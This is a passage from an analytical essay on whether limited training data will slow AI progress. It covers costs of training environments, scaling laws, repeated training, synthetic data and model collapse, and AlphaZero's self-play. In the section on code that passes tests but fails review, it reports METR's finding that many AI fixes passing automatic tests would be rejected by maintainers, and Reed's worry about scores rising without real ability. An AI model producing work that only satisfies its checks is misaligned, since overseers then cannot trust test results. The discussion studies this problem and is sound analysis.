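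Mechanize advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for these engineers. If each engineer builds about 50 tasks a year, labour alone costs $6,000 to $8,000 per task. Not all of the company's roughly 35 staff build tasks, but if they did, they would finish about 1,750 a year. With a fixed staff and a fixed method, the number of new tasks each year would stay constant, as the fourth premise assumes.

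Better AI makes a given training task cheaper to build but also less worth building. Mechanize, which sells training environments, already has AI agents write most of its engineers' code and expects to automate more of the process. Mercor, which also sells environments, now spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). But a task is useful only if current models fail at it, so Mechanize also expects future tasks to become so complex that each will need a team of engineers.

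Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Barber and Denain report that developers want a model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of its attempts at a new task. Once it succeeds in about 70%, they may discard the task. If suppliers build 100,000 tasks a year and each stays useful for a year, the stock of useful tasks levels off at 100,000. The model keeps what it learned from discarded tasks, so this limit matters less than it may seem.

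Barber and Denain's interviewees usually paid or charged $200 to $2,000 per task. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000 and a good replica of a product like Slack about $300,000, though one such replica can support hundreds of tasks. At those prices per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks if none of it went to replicas. The number of tasks must have grown quickly as developers' budgets rose from almost nothing, but nobody outside the companies has counted the tasks or determined how many are good.

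Lambert reports that "countless researchers" consider many of the training environments their companies buy to be poor, yet the leading companies see a clear return on the money. He thinks the faults are fixable. If he is right, the useful supply could rise without any increase in spending, but only once. For example, if half of all tasks are worthless, fixing them all would double the useful supply, with no further gain to be had from repairs. Bad environments can also do harm. A practitioner whose advice appears in Latent Space would rather an environment crashed than silently corrupted the data, and treats a failure rate above 5% as a reason to repair the environment before looking for faults in the model.

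### Records of use and of real work

Most knowledge of how people do their jobs is inside companies. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, says the clearest picture of economically valuable work is found there. AI companies could record that work directly, or learn from what happens when customers use their models.

Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years' worth of experience of that job within four months. Skills specific to one person's role would take longer, because the AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

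Recording more people at once produces more data but not longer records. After four months, none of those 1,000 people has a recording of a two-year project. Reed asks for records of such long projects when he lists the skills involved in running huge computing clusters or producing chips. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, it would take months to collect enough data to begin, and the first attempt to train on it would fail. For work that takes years to succeed or fail, the longest available record grows by one year per year, however much a company spends. This is the strongest argument for the sceptics' premise, though it matters less if a model can learn to do long projects from records of their parts.

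Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens, enough to delay running out of text by about a year and a half. But training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy, and rival companies control the platforms, so probably no developer could use all of this text.

Firms have commercial reasons not to share their data. Davidson acknowledges that many companies' data protects them from competitors, and that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data. He expects firms to become more willing to share, because an AI company could pay a firm more for its data than the firm would ever earn from it, or could train a model that only that firm may use. The second arrangement is easier to agree on but slows learning, because data isn't pooled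 across firms. He also expects competition to pressure holdouts once one firm in their industry has adopted AI.

Some firms are already cooperating with AI developers. Barber and Denain list partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. But Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

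No one knows how fast the usable part of these records grows. Records of AI use should multiply as more people use AI, but the amount that companies may train on depends on contracts and laws. That amount could stay near zero for years in one industry and jump within a month in another, a pattern that neither a linear nor an exponential curve describes well.

### What the spending shows

Developers' spending on outside data grew to billions of dollars a year in roughly two years, according to Transformer. Barber and Denain relay that Anthropic alone had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. This is consistent with Depue's estimate of $7 billion a year for all developers. By contrast, OpenAI expected its spending on training data to fall from $500 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss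 in 2026 according to report*. The age of the internal documents is unclear, and the expected fall is hard to reconcile with the growth of OpenAI's suppliers.

Companies could afford to continue this for some time. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, so data is still a small part of the cost. Payments to outside suppliers don't include what companies spend on producing data themselves. Transformer cites guesses that this takes around 20% of their computing power.

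But exponential spending can still produce a constant flow of useful data. If a company doubles its budget every year and the cost of a useful task also doubles, it gets the same number of tasks each year, and the fourth premise is true. If the cost rises by 40% a year, the number of tasks grows by 43% a year, which is exponential but much slower than the growth in spending.

Useful data could become more expensive because tasks have to get harder as models improve, and developers will turn to rarer experts once they have used the common ones. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so a company that starts insisting on exclusivity spends more without getting more data. When suppliers sell the same tasks to several developers, adding up the developers' spending counts the same data more than once. Automation, on the other hand, lowers costs. No one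 has published prices over time for tasks of comparable usefulness, which would show whether useful data is getting more expensive overall.

The total needed is also unknown. A commenter in the forum discussion *I think I agree with this?* asks what it would cost to train AI on every major job as intensively as it is now trained on mathematics and coding, and how far that cost will fall as AI takes over part of the work. Suppose there are 500 such jobs and each needs 10,000 tasks at $2,000 per task. The total would be $10 billion, not much more than Depue thinks developers already spend in a year. If each job needed a million tasks, it would be $1 trillion. The cost depends almost entirely on how many examples a model needs, which depends on how efficiently it learns.

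### An argument from the opposite fact

Some of Davidson's opponents argue that AI progress has depended on exponential, not linear, growth in data. They argue that this growth can't continue, let alone speed up as an intelligence explosion would seem to require.

A sceptic would do better to argue that training data has grown exponentially so far but will soon slow. If data had grown linearly all along, time horizons would have grown exponentially anyway, and there would be little reason to think that linear data prevents exponential progress. Pretraining sets in fact grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the supply of text grew by perhaps a tenth a year or less. Growth in pretraining data should therefore slow sharply within a few years unless developers find another source. Mercor's forecast is the only sign so far of a similar slowdown in spending on experts and environments.

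Davidson replies that an explosion driven by better software would not need more data. Software progress means getting the same capability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Experiments also need computing power, which he treats as a separate constraint.

His reply works against a shortage of data, but he concedes that the problem of data quality is harder to dismiss. He finds it plausible that much of the measured saving in computing power came from better data rather than better algorithms. Developers got that better data largely by filtering what people had already written and by paying experts to write more. If AI has to keep improving at the same pace without more data, the data will have to keep getting better, and developers will not be able to buy data from people once it has to be better than the best human experts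 can produce.

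## How much capability additional data buys

Slow growth in training data would matter little if each addition improved models a great deal, or if later models learned much more from the same data. Researchers have measured how a model's error falls as its training set grows, and they find steeply diminishing returns. They know far less about whether models are getting better at learning from a given amount of data, which the sceptics' argument also depends on.

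### The scaling law for data

In pretraining, a model's error measures how badly it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the most widely used one term by term:

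error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the error that no model can get below, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. A/N^α is the error from making the model too small, and B/D^β is the error from training it on too little text. If the model is large enough for A/N^α to vanish, the only error above E is the reducible error, B/D^β, which more data can remove.

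Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, where β is the exponent for how error falls as data grows. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated β at about 0.28, which implies about 12 times as much data. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated it from the same experiments at about 0.37, which implies 6.5 times as much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the error could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. Their exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 imply 18 to 20 times as much.

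If β is 0.28 and each year adds as much data as there was at the start, there is 1 + t times the original amount after t years, and the first halving takes about 11 years. The next requires 141 times the original amount and takes about 130 more years. If data instead triples every year, each halving takes about 2.3 years. With β at 0.37, the second halving under linear growth still takes much longer than the first, about 36 years compared with 5.5.

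Public text grows more slowly than in the linear case. If it grew each year by a tenth of the original amount, near the top of the estimated range for the indexed web, the first halving would take more than a century.

### Effective data

These calculations assume that models always learn equally well from a given amount of data. To drop that assumption, we can define effective data as the amount of data multiplied by sample efficiency, with efficiency set to 1 for the starting model. A model that needs half as much data as the starting model to reach the same error has an efficiency of 2, so 10 trillion tokens give it 20 trillion tokens of effective data.

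Suppose data grows linearly as before but efficiency triples every year. Effective data after t years is (1 + t) × 3^t times the original, which reaches 12 times after about 1.4 years.

| | First halving | Second halving | Later halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear data, constant efficiency | 11 years | 130 years | Each 12 times as long as the last |
| Data tripling yearly, constant efficiency | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
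| Linear data, efficiency tripling yearly | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | Approaching 2.3 years |

In the last row, new data speeds up the early halvings, but its contribution fades until the pace depends on efficiency alone. Error would keep falling exponentially towards the floor even if people stopped producing data. The tripling is only an assumption, but it shows that slow data growth and diminishing returns are not enough to support the sceptics' conclusion. They also need the premise that efficiency isn't growing exponentially, or is doing so only slowly.

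### Error and ability

The scaling law predicts a model's error, not whether it can do useful work such as writing a contract. Researchers often convert error into perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a guesser as uncertain as the model. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with 200 million tokens of text, the standard training method reached an error of 3.75, or a perplexity of about 43. They estimated that their best method could reach 3.17, or about 24.

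Models with lower error usually perform better, but not always. Kim and colleagues chose their methods by error alone, and when they tested the models on three easy benchmarks, those with lower error also made fewer mistakes. But in one of Lovelace and colleagues' comparisons, the model with the lower perplexity (19.3 versus 20.4) did slightly worse on a set of 19 language tasks.

The returns to data may also look better when measured in units other than error. Suppose that every halving of the reducible error made a model's time horizon ten times as long. Nobody has established such a rule, but if it held, the horizon would grow almost in proportion to the amount of data. With data growing linearly, the horizon would be ten times as long after 11 years and 100 times as long after 140, by which time the error would have almost stopped falling. If data tripled every year, the horizon would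 grow exponentially.

### Examples of a single concept

The scaling law averages over all kinds of text, but the sceptics are mostly concerned with particular skills. Vishaal Udandarao, Ameya Prabhu and colleagues came closer to measuring these in a 2024 study of models that learn from captioned images. They counted how often each of about 4,000 concepts appeared in five training sets, and compared the counts with how well 34 models recognised or drew those concepts. Performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in examples, so linear gains required exponentially more examples.

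Most of this evidence compares common concepts with rare ones, and common concepts might be easier for other reasons, though the researchers did check that the pattern wasn't simply due to test images resembling training images. Later results for language models partly support this pattern. Among models of different designs and sizes trained on the same text, most recalled frequent facts about equally well but differed markedly on rare ones. Frequency therefore matters for language too, though this comparison doesn't test whether the gains follow the same curve. The differences on rare facts also suggest that the number of examples needed depends on the model, and so could fall.

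Steady improvement in a skill requires exponentially more examples, but these are easy to collect when the starting number is small. If a skill appears ten times in the training data, a developer can multiply the examples by 100 by collecting 990 more. For a skill with a million examples, the same increase takes 99 million more. Diminishing returns should therefore slow progress most in skills that already have many examples, while skills with few can improve quickly once someone gathers data for them. This fits AI advancing one field at a time better than it fits a general slowdown.

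### Training on the same text again

The simplest way to get more from a fixed body of text is to train on it repeatedly. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for what this is worth, which Lovelace and colleagues reproduce:

effective data = U × (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes over them, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* is 15, which is close to the fitted value, four passes in total are worth the same as one pass over 3.7 times as much text, and 16 passes are worth the same as one pass over about 10.5 times as much. No number of passes could be worth more than one pass over 16 times as much text.

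Even this formula is too optimistic, because repetition eventually makes models worse. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on up to 16 passes and found that they began to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. Larger models overfitted sooner, and each extra pass did more damage than the last. The simplest version of their own formula adds a penalty proportional to R × N/U, the number of extra passes multiplied by the size of the model relative to its text.

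For 500 million tokens and a fixed computing budget, the optimal choice under Muennighoff's formula was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes over the data. Under Lovelace and colleagues' formula, it was a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, which reached a lower perplexity (17.7, compared with 19.3).

Developers can also make overfitting less likely. Kim and colleagues used up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions (ensembling). With 200 million tokens, five models together did as well as the standard method would have with 3.75 times as much text. They got their larger figure of 5.17 times by extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

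Similar methods helped when an existing model received further training in mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and then combined averaged 40.6% across three tests, while a model from a standard run on all 73 billion available tokens averaged 39.2%. Part of that gain came from better training settings, which might have helped the larger run too.

Improved pretraining methods appear to multiply data efficiency by a constant. Kim and colleagues found almost the same exponent and floor for their standard and improved methods, so the improved ones should need about a fifth as much data at any scale. But this does not make the curve steeper. In the worked example with linear data, a 5.17-fold gain is worth about four years of new data, and the next halving still takes 12 times as much effective data. Efficiency would grow exponentially only if such gains kept arriving at a steady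 rate.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) pushed repetition much further. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and saved a copy after every second pass. Each new copy learned from the previous one's predictions as well as from the text. They then combined the copies, giving more weight to those that most improved the joint predictions on separate text. After 960 passes in total, the combination had the same error as an ordinary small model trained on about 12.9 times as much text.

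Most of that gain took only 256 passes. With that many, an ordinary ensemble reached about 10 times, and Mandal and colleagues' method reached about 12 times. Nearly quadrupling the passes raised that multiple by less than one. Training on 960 passes instead of one also takes 960 times as much computing power, or about four years of growth at the recent fivefold annual rate. We can't infer a trend from the rise between Kim and colleagues' 2025 figure and Mandal and colleagues' 2026 figure, because the two teams used different baselines.

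### Comparisons with people

The training sets in these experiments are about as large as Patel's estimate of the language a person encounters by adulthood, 200 million words, but the models perform far worse than a person. Mandal and colleagues' best combination correctly answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would score about 25%. The comparison is imperfect because the models learned from web pages rather than childhood experience, and could not see or handle anything they read about.

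Patel considers that objection in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He estimates that everything a person sees and hears amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far fewer than the trillions that leading models use. He adds that blind and deaf people receive much less sensory data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

Others object that evolution gave people a head start. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to store the equivalent of a pretrained model. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution may instead have found better settings and goals for learning. He adds that a head start would not explain why models need so many demonstrations of each new skill even after pretraining.

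Bigger models would not close the gap in data efficiency between models and people either, according to the scaling law. In a model that makes the best use of its computing power, limited size and limited data cause similar amounts of error. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents (0.34 for size and 0.28 for data), removing the size error would let the data error grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the total. The model could then perform equally well with about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)), which Patel rounds to 10. He estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than models.

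That calculation extrapolates the formula a long way. Bryant (2026) notes in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the formula predicts infinite error as the data shrinks to nothing, whereas a real model's error should level off at that of an uninformed guess. But Kim and colleagues' experiments also suggest that increasing model size is not enough. With well-chosen settings, they estimated that making a single model infinitely large would yield only a 2.29-fold gain.

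*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* raises the same objection about evolution in its reply to the commenter who pointed to how little data people need. If Patel's genome argument holds, human learning shows that a much more efficient learning method is possible, but not how soon anyone will find it.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as learning. Davidson points out in his Forethought essay that models already learn far more efficiently from material in their prompt than in training. A model can read the manual for a new tool and start using it, much as a person would. However, current models learn less deeply this way and don't retain what they learn.

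### Better algorithms or better data

Developers have clearly learned to use computing power more efficiently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about tenfold every year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If data needs had fallen even a third as fast, the assumed yearly tripling of sample efficiency would be realistic.

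Saving computing power doesn't necessarily save data, though. A design that gets the same result with half as many calculations per token still needs just as many tokens. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that better algorithms for classifying images had mostly reduced the computing power needed, not the amount of data. Kim and colleagues saved data by using more computing power.

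It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from algorithms. Epoch AI notes that tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although their designs are not radically different. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that better training data explains most of the difference. His main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge numbers of synthetic problems similar to those developers use to test models, which Millidge compares to drilling a child for an exam from birth.

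Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed an experiment that would train old and new designs on both old and new data. Patel and Jerry Han later ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the computing power needed 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold. Together they had cut it only about 15-fold, by their estimate of the yearly gain, so the benefits seem to overlap.

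This is good evidence for Millidge's claim, but only for small models. Patel and Han suspect that large models have enough spare capacity to benefit from mediocre text, so careful filtering may matter less for them. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which experiments on small models can't show.

Better data of this kind can use up the supply of text faster. Most of the newer datasets in Patel and Han's study were selected from the same collection of web pages. If a developer divides a 12-fold saving in computing power equally between a smaller model and a smaller training set, the training set becomes about 3.5 times smaller. But if the developer's filter keeps only one page in ten, the project needs nearly three times as much raw text as before, even though training is more efficient per token. If much past progress came from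 such filtering, that progress can't continue indefinitely, which supports the sceptics. Patel and Han relay Greenblatt's reply that automated researchers could easily test many ways of improving a dataset, so this kind of progress might speed up.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that the algorithms themselves have improved nearly as fast as the headline figures suggest. He accepts that the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, was a huge advance when it replaced earlier designs in 2017 and 2018. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since then have probably cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He stresses that he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

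His doubts rely partly on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, summarised in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They found that most of the innovations they tested brought small gains, and that most of the measured progress came from innovations whose advantage grows with computing power. Epoch AI reports that in these experiments a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in very small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Comparisons of ever-larger models over the years would therefore show efficiency rising even if nobody had invented anything since the Transformer. But these results don't refute Millidge, because Gundlach and colleagues measured error on ordinary text, which data aimed at particular tasks wouldn't necessarily reduce.

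Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these rough guesses to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

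None of these estimates gives the rate at which sample efficiency is improving. If all of Byrnes's 30% annual efficiency gain went into reducing the data needed, and the supply of data grew linearly, the first halving of the reducible error would take 3.6 years and the second 6.2, with later ones approaching 9.4 years each. These times are much shorter than the sceptics' argument implies without efficiency gains, but far longer than if efficiency tripled every year. The true rate for data could be lower than 30%, because Byrnes's figure is for computing power.

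Davidson and Patel, the main opponents in this dispute, agree that no one knows how fast the sample efficiency of training is improving. Davidson writes that it is unclear how much it has risen, and is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people's sample efficiency. Patel doubts that it has improved much in the last few years. His experiment with Han could not settle the question because they held computing power fixed and let the amount of data vary. A direct test would give each year's training method the same limited text and as much computing power as it could use, then compare the resulting models' abilities.

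## Whether AI systems can produce the data they lack

Developers who cannot find or buy enough data can have AI make it. In chess and Go, a program reached superhuman strength without training on any human games. This works when the results can be checked by something other than the model, such as the rules of a game or a program that verifies proofs. Sceptics argue that most work has no such check.

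### Practice with an automatic check

In mathematics, a model can make its own training data in four steps:

1. The model writes many problems, or variations on existing ones.
2. It attempts each problem many times.
3. A program checks the answers and discards the attempts that fail.
4. Developers train the model on the attempts that passed, and the improved model starts again.

The loop works because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts. If it makes 100 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, it produces about 5,000 correct solutions and has a 99.4% chance of solving any given problem at least once. Those solutions are much better than its average attempt, so training on them improves the model. But if it succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts would give it about a 1% chance of solving a given problem.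 The problems therefore have to stay close to what the model can already do.

The clearest example is DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with a neural network whose parameters were random. For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is (p) and how the game will end (v). Before each move, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations guided by these estimates, which gave it better move probabilities (π) than the network's own. It played both sides until the rules determined the result (z): 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

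(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² is the squared error in the predicted result. The middle term shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, and c‖θ‖² keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. After four hours, it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It also rediscovered the 12 most common human openings.

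AlphaZero learned inefficiently but made up for it by playing far more games than a person could. Someone playing ten a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. This was possible because Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the exact rules, so it could simulate every move and score every finished game without waiting for anything in the outside world.

Of the tasks language models do, mathematics and code come closest to these conditions. The publication Transformer reports that machine-made data has been fairly effective at filling gaps in both. Results from 2025 and 2026 fit this, including AI models' gold-medal-level scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and coding agents that work alone for hours. It is unclear how much of that ability came from machine-made data, because companies keep their training methods secret and also pay people for a lot of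 material on both subjects.

Companies also train small models on the output of large ones. This makes existing abilities cheaper to use, but it doesn't produce abilities the large model lacked.

### Training on unchecked output

Training on unchecked model output can make models worse, which researchers call model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it write a replacement for the whole text. They trained the next model on the replacement and repeated the process several times. The models became worse at predicting real text. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, the decline was minor.

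When each model learns only from text written by the previous one, rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, the next model never learns that the disease exists, and later models can't recover it from their predecessors' text.

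In practice, developers keep their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Error rose when each model's output replaced the previous text, but stayed level or fell when they added it to all the earlier text. They also analyzed a much simpler setting, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to the previous model's output. There, every round adds the same amount of error if new data replaces old. But if all the data accumulates, round i adds at most 1/i² as much as the first, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error.

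| Models trained in sequence | Output replaces old data | Output replaces old data, but there is more each time | All data accumulates (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

These figures are multiples of the first model's error. In the middle column, error keeps growing slowly once the original data is gone, so volume alone isn't enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise concludes that collapse is inevitable with machine-made data alone and that accumulating real data can reduce it.

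However, a model can avoid collapse without improving. In the last column, error stays bounded but doesn't fall. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, a training set with as little as 0.1% machine-made data can stop a model from improving as the set grows. The sceptic's argument would hold even without collapse if unchecked machine-made text stopped helping.

AI-generated text can help train new models a good deal, within limits. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of training data, a mixture of one-third web pages rephrased by another model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text. Training only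 on textbooks that a model had written from scratch gave notably worse results, although mixing one-third textbooks with web text eventually beat web text alone.

Rephrasing makes what people wrote clearer but adds no knowledge of the world. Kang and colleagues compared the mixture with unfiltered web pages, so part of the gain may come from cleaner text, which ordinary filtering might also have provided. They tested only one round of training, and a second might add much less.

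The mathematics loop works because it selects outputs that are correct, and none of these experiments did that. A model could judge its own output, but *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that such self-correction usually stops helping within a few rounds and can reinforce mistakes.

### Work without records

Reed argues that AI companies cannot extend these methods to most work, because people have described most jobs but rarely recorded the steps. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make models as good at coding as they are now. The early 2026 payroll of the data supplier Mercor would buy about 15,000 hours a day at its top rate, so ten billion hours would take about 1,800 years. Reed thinks most occupations are now where coding would have been without the internet,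 since nothing like GitHub, the site where programmers share code, exists for negotiating or for raising money from investors.

But AlphaZero had no records of human play either. It had only the rules of each game and produced its own records by playing. The same reply applies to Reed's example of the card game Dominion, because a program can apply the rules and count the points. A developer who cared enough could train a model on millions of simulated games. The example shows that reading about a task is a poor substitute for practice, but the practice doesn't have to come from people. Missing records are a serious obstacle only where nobody can simulate the task and score the result.

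### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Reed thinks this is true of most of the economy, because AI researchers confined to a data centre could not score tasks they don't yet understand. He asks how a future Claude could check that its successor had become better at being president with only a test of presidential skill. He thinks scores would probably rise sharply, but the abilities would fail outside the data centre. He calls this outcome a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

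Reed's evidence is that project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written code that passes automatic grading. The primary study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives a model a real issue from a public software project and runs tests on its fix. Reed describes the graders as AI, but they are ordinary automatic tests. METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 fixes by five models for 95 issues in three projects. METR did not say whether a person or a model had written the fixes.

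The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68% of these, so METR measured the models against that figure rather than 100%. Even so, maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' fixes that passed the tests. Some of these didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written.

Reed infers that developers can raise test scores without producing more code that maintainers would accept. METR's results partly support him. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before it, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its fixes, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had brought a large increase in acceptance. Overall, METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. Counting only models that were the best of their time, the difference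 was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. METR also stresses that the models had one attempt and no feedback, unlike human programmers, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults.

An unreliable check does most damage on hard problems. Suppose a test passes every correct solution but also 5% of wrong ones:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Correct solutions kept, per 100 attempts | Wrong solutions kept | Share of kept solutions that are wrong |
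|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 49% |
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 83% |

A model at the limit of its ability would learn mostly from mistakes, so tests have to become more reliable as problems get harder. This seems feasible in coding. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests can also be too strict, because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular fix, but that such flaws are now easier to detect. Developers could also score style and project standards, which the tests in METR's study ignored. A test of restaurant management is harder to fix this way. Reed, crediting Scott Alexander, says the only informative test is to open a restaurant and manage it.

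### Preferences that do not exist yet

Reed says some information cannot be in any simulation because people create it by acting. Buyers reveal what they want when someone offers them a product at a price, and until then there may be no fact that an AI system in a data centre could discover. Reed associates this idea with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game of war and diplomacy that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and within minutes the game looks little like his plan. AlphaZero beat Stockfish without having practised against it, but a program can learn what it needs for chess by playing both sides because a chess opponent has only one aim, whereas allies and customers may want many different things.

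The example isn't enough to support Reed's conclusion, though. His opponents can't foresee how the game will go either, yet one of them wins. To outdo people at business or diplomacy, an AI would have to respond to events better than they do, but it wouldn't have to predict everything beforehand. It would still need contact with real people, and how much would depend on how quickly it learns.

### Learning methods that carry over

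Davidson's main reply, in his Forethought essay, is about this speed of learning. He agrees that a model trained in a data centre could not simply take over most jobs, but he argues that training methods transfer well even though trained networks transfer poorly. AlphaZero illustrates both points. Silver and colleagues used almost identical settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The Transformer design, developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people also use it to study string theory.

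Davidson concludes that an AI using a learning method developed on digital tasks could probably learn a real job from as little data as a person needs, or less. To find such a method, a company could develop candidates on coding and mathematics, test them on something very different, such as World of Warcraft or a government's IT system, and keep adjusting them until they worked there too. It could also test them on some real work, including AI research.

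Davidson's argument requires that one method can learn many things from little data. AlphaZero and the Transformer are poor evidence for this, though they are good evidence that one method can learn many things when data is plentiful. AlphaZero learned three two-player board games with exact rules, and it played more than 20 million games of each. Language models built on the Transformer still learn from far more text than any person reads.

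Tricks that save data may transfer worse than other methods. The rules of Go are the same however the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, turned each position into eight. Silver and colleagues dropped this trick from AlphaZero because chess and shogi lack that symmetry. A method that learned digital tasks from few examples might similarly depend on a feature that other tasks lack, such as being able to undo a mistake and immediately try again.

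People are better evidence for Davidson's view, since they learn from little data in fields that evolution did not prepare them for. But they are a single case, and Reed points out that humans evolved in response to a diverse set of real problems, which researchers in a data centre would lack. Davidson answers that evolution was not directed at transfer, whereas a company could measure transfer and deliberately improve it. A method that transferred between very different digital tasks would be evidence that it might also work outside the computer. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a method, so the argument still rests on analogy.

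In the December 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel calls it implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would invent a new way of learning, a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. But researchers can build an ability they lack, as AlphaZero's designers did when they made a program that played chess far better than they could. The more serious difficulty is that current agents do worst at open-ended research, as the two rejected NeurIPS papers showed, and inventing a new way to learn is among the most open-ended research problems.

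### What the recordings would be worth

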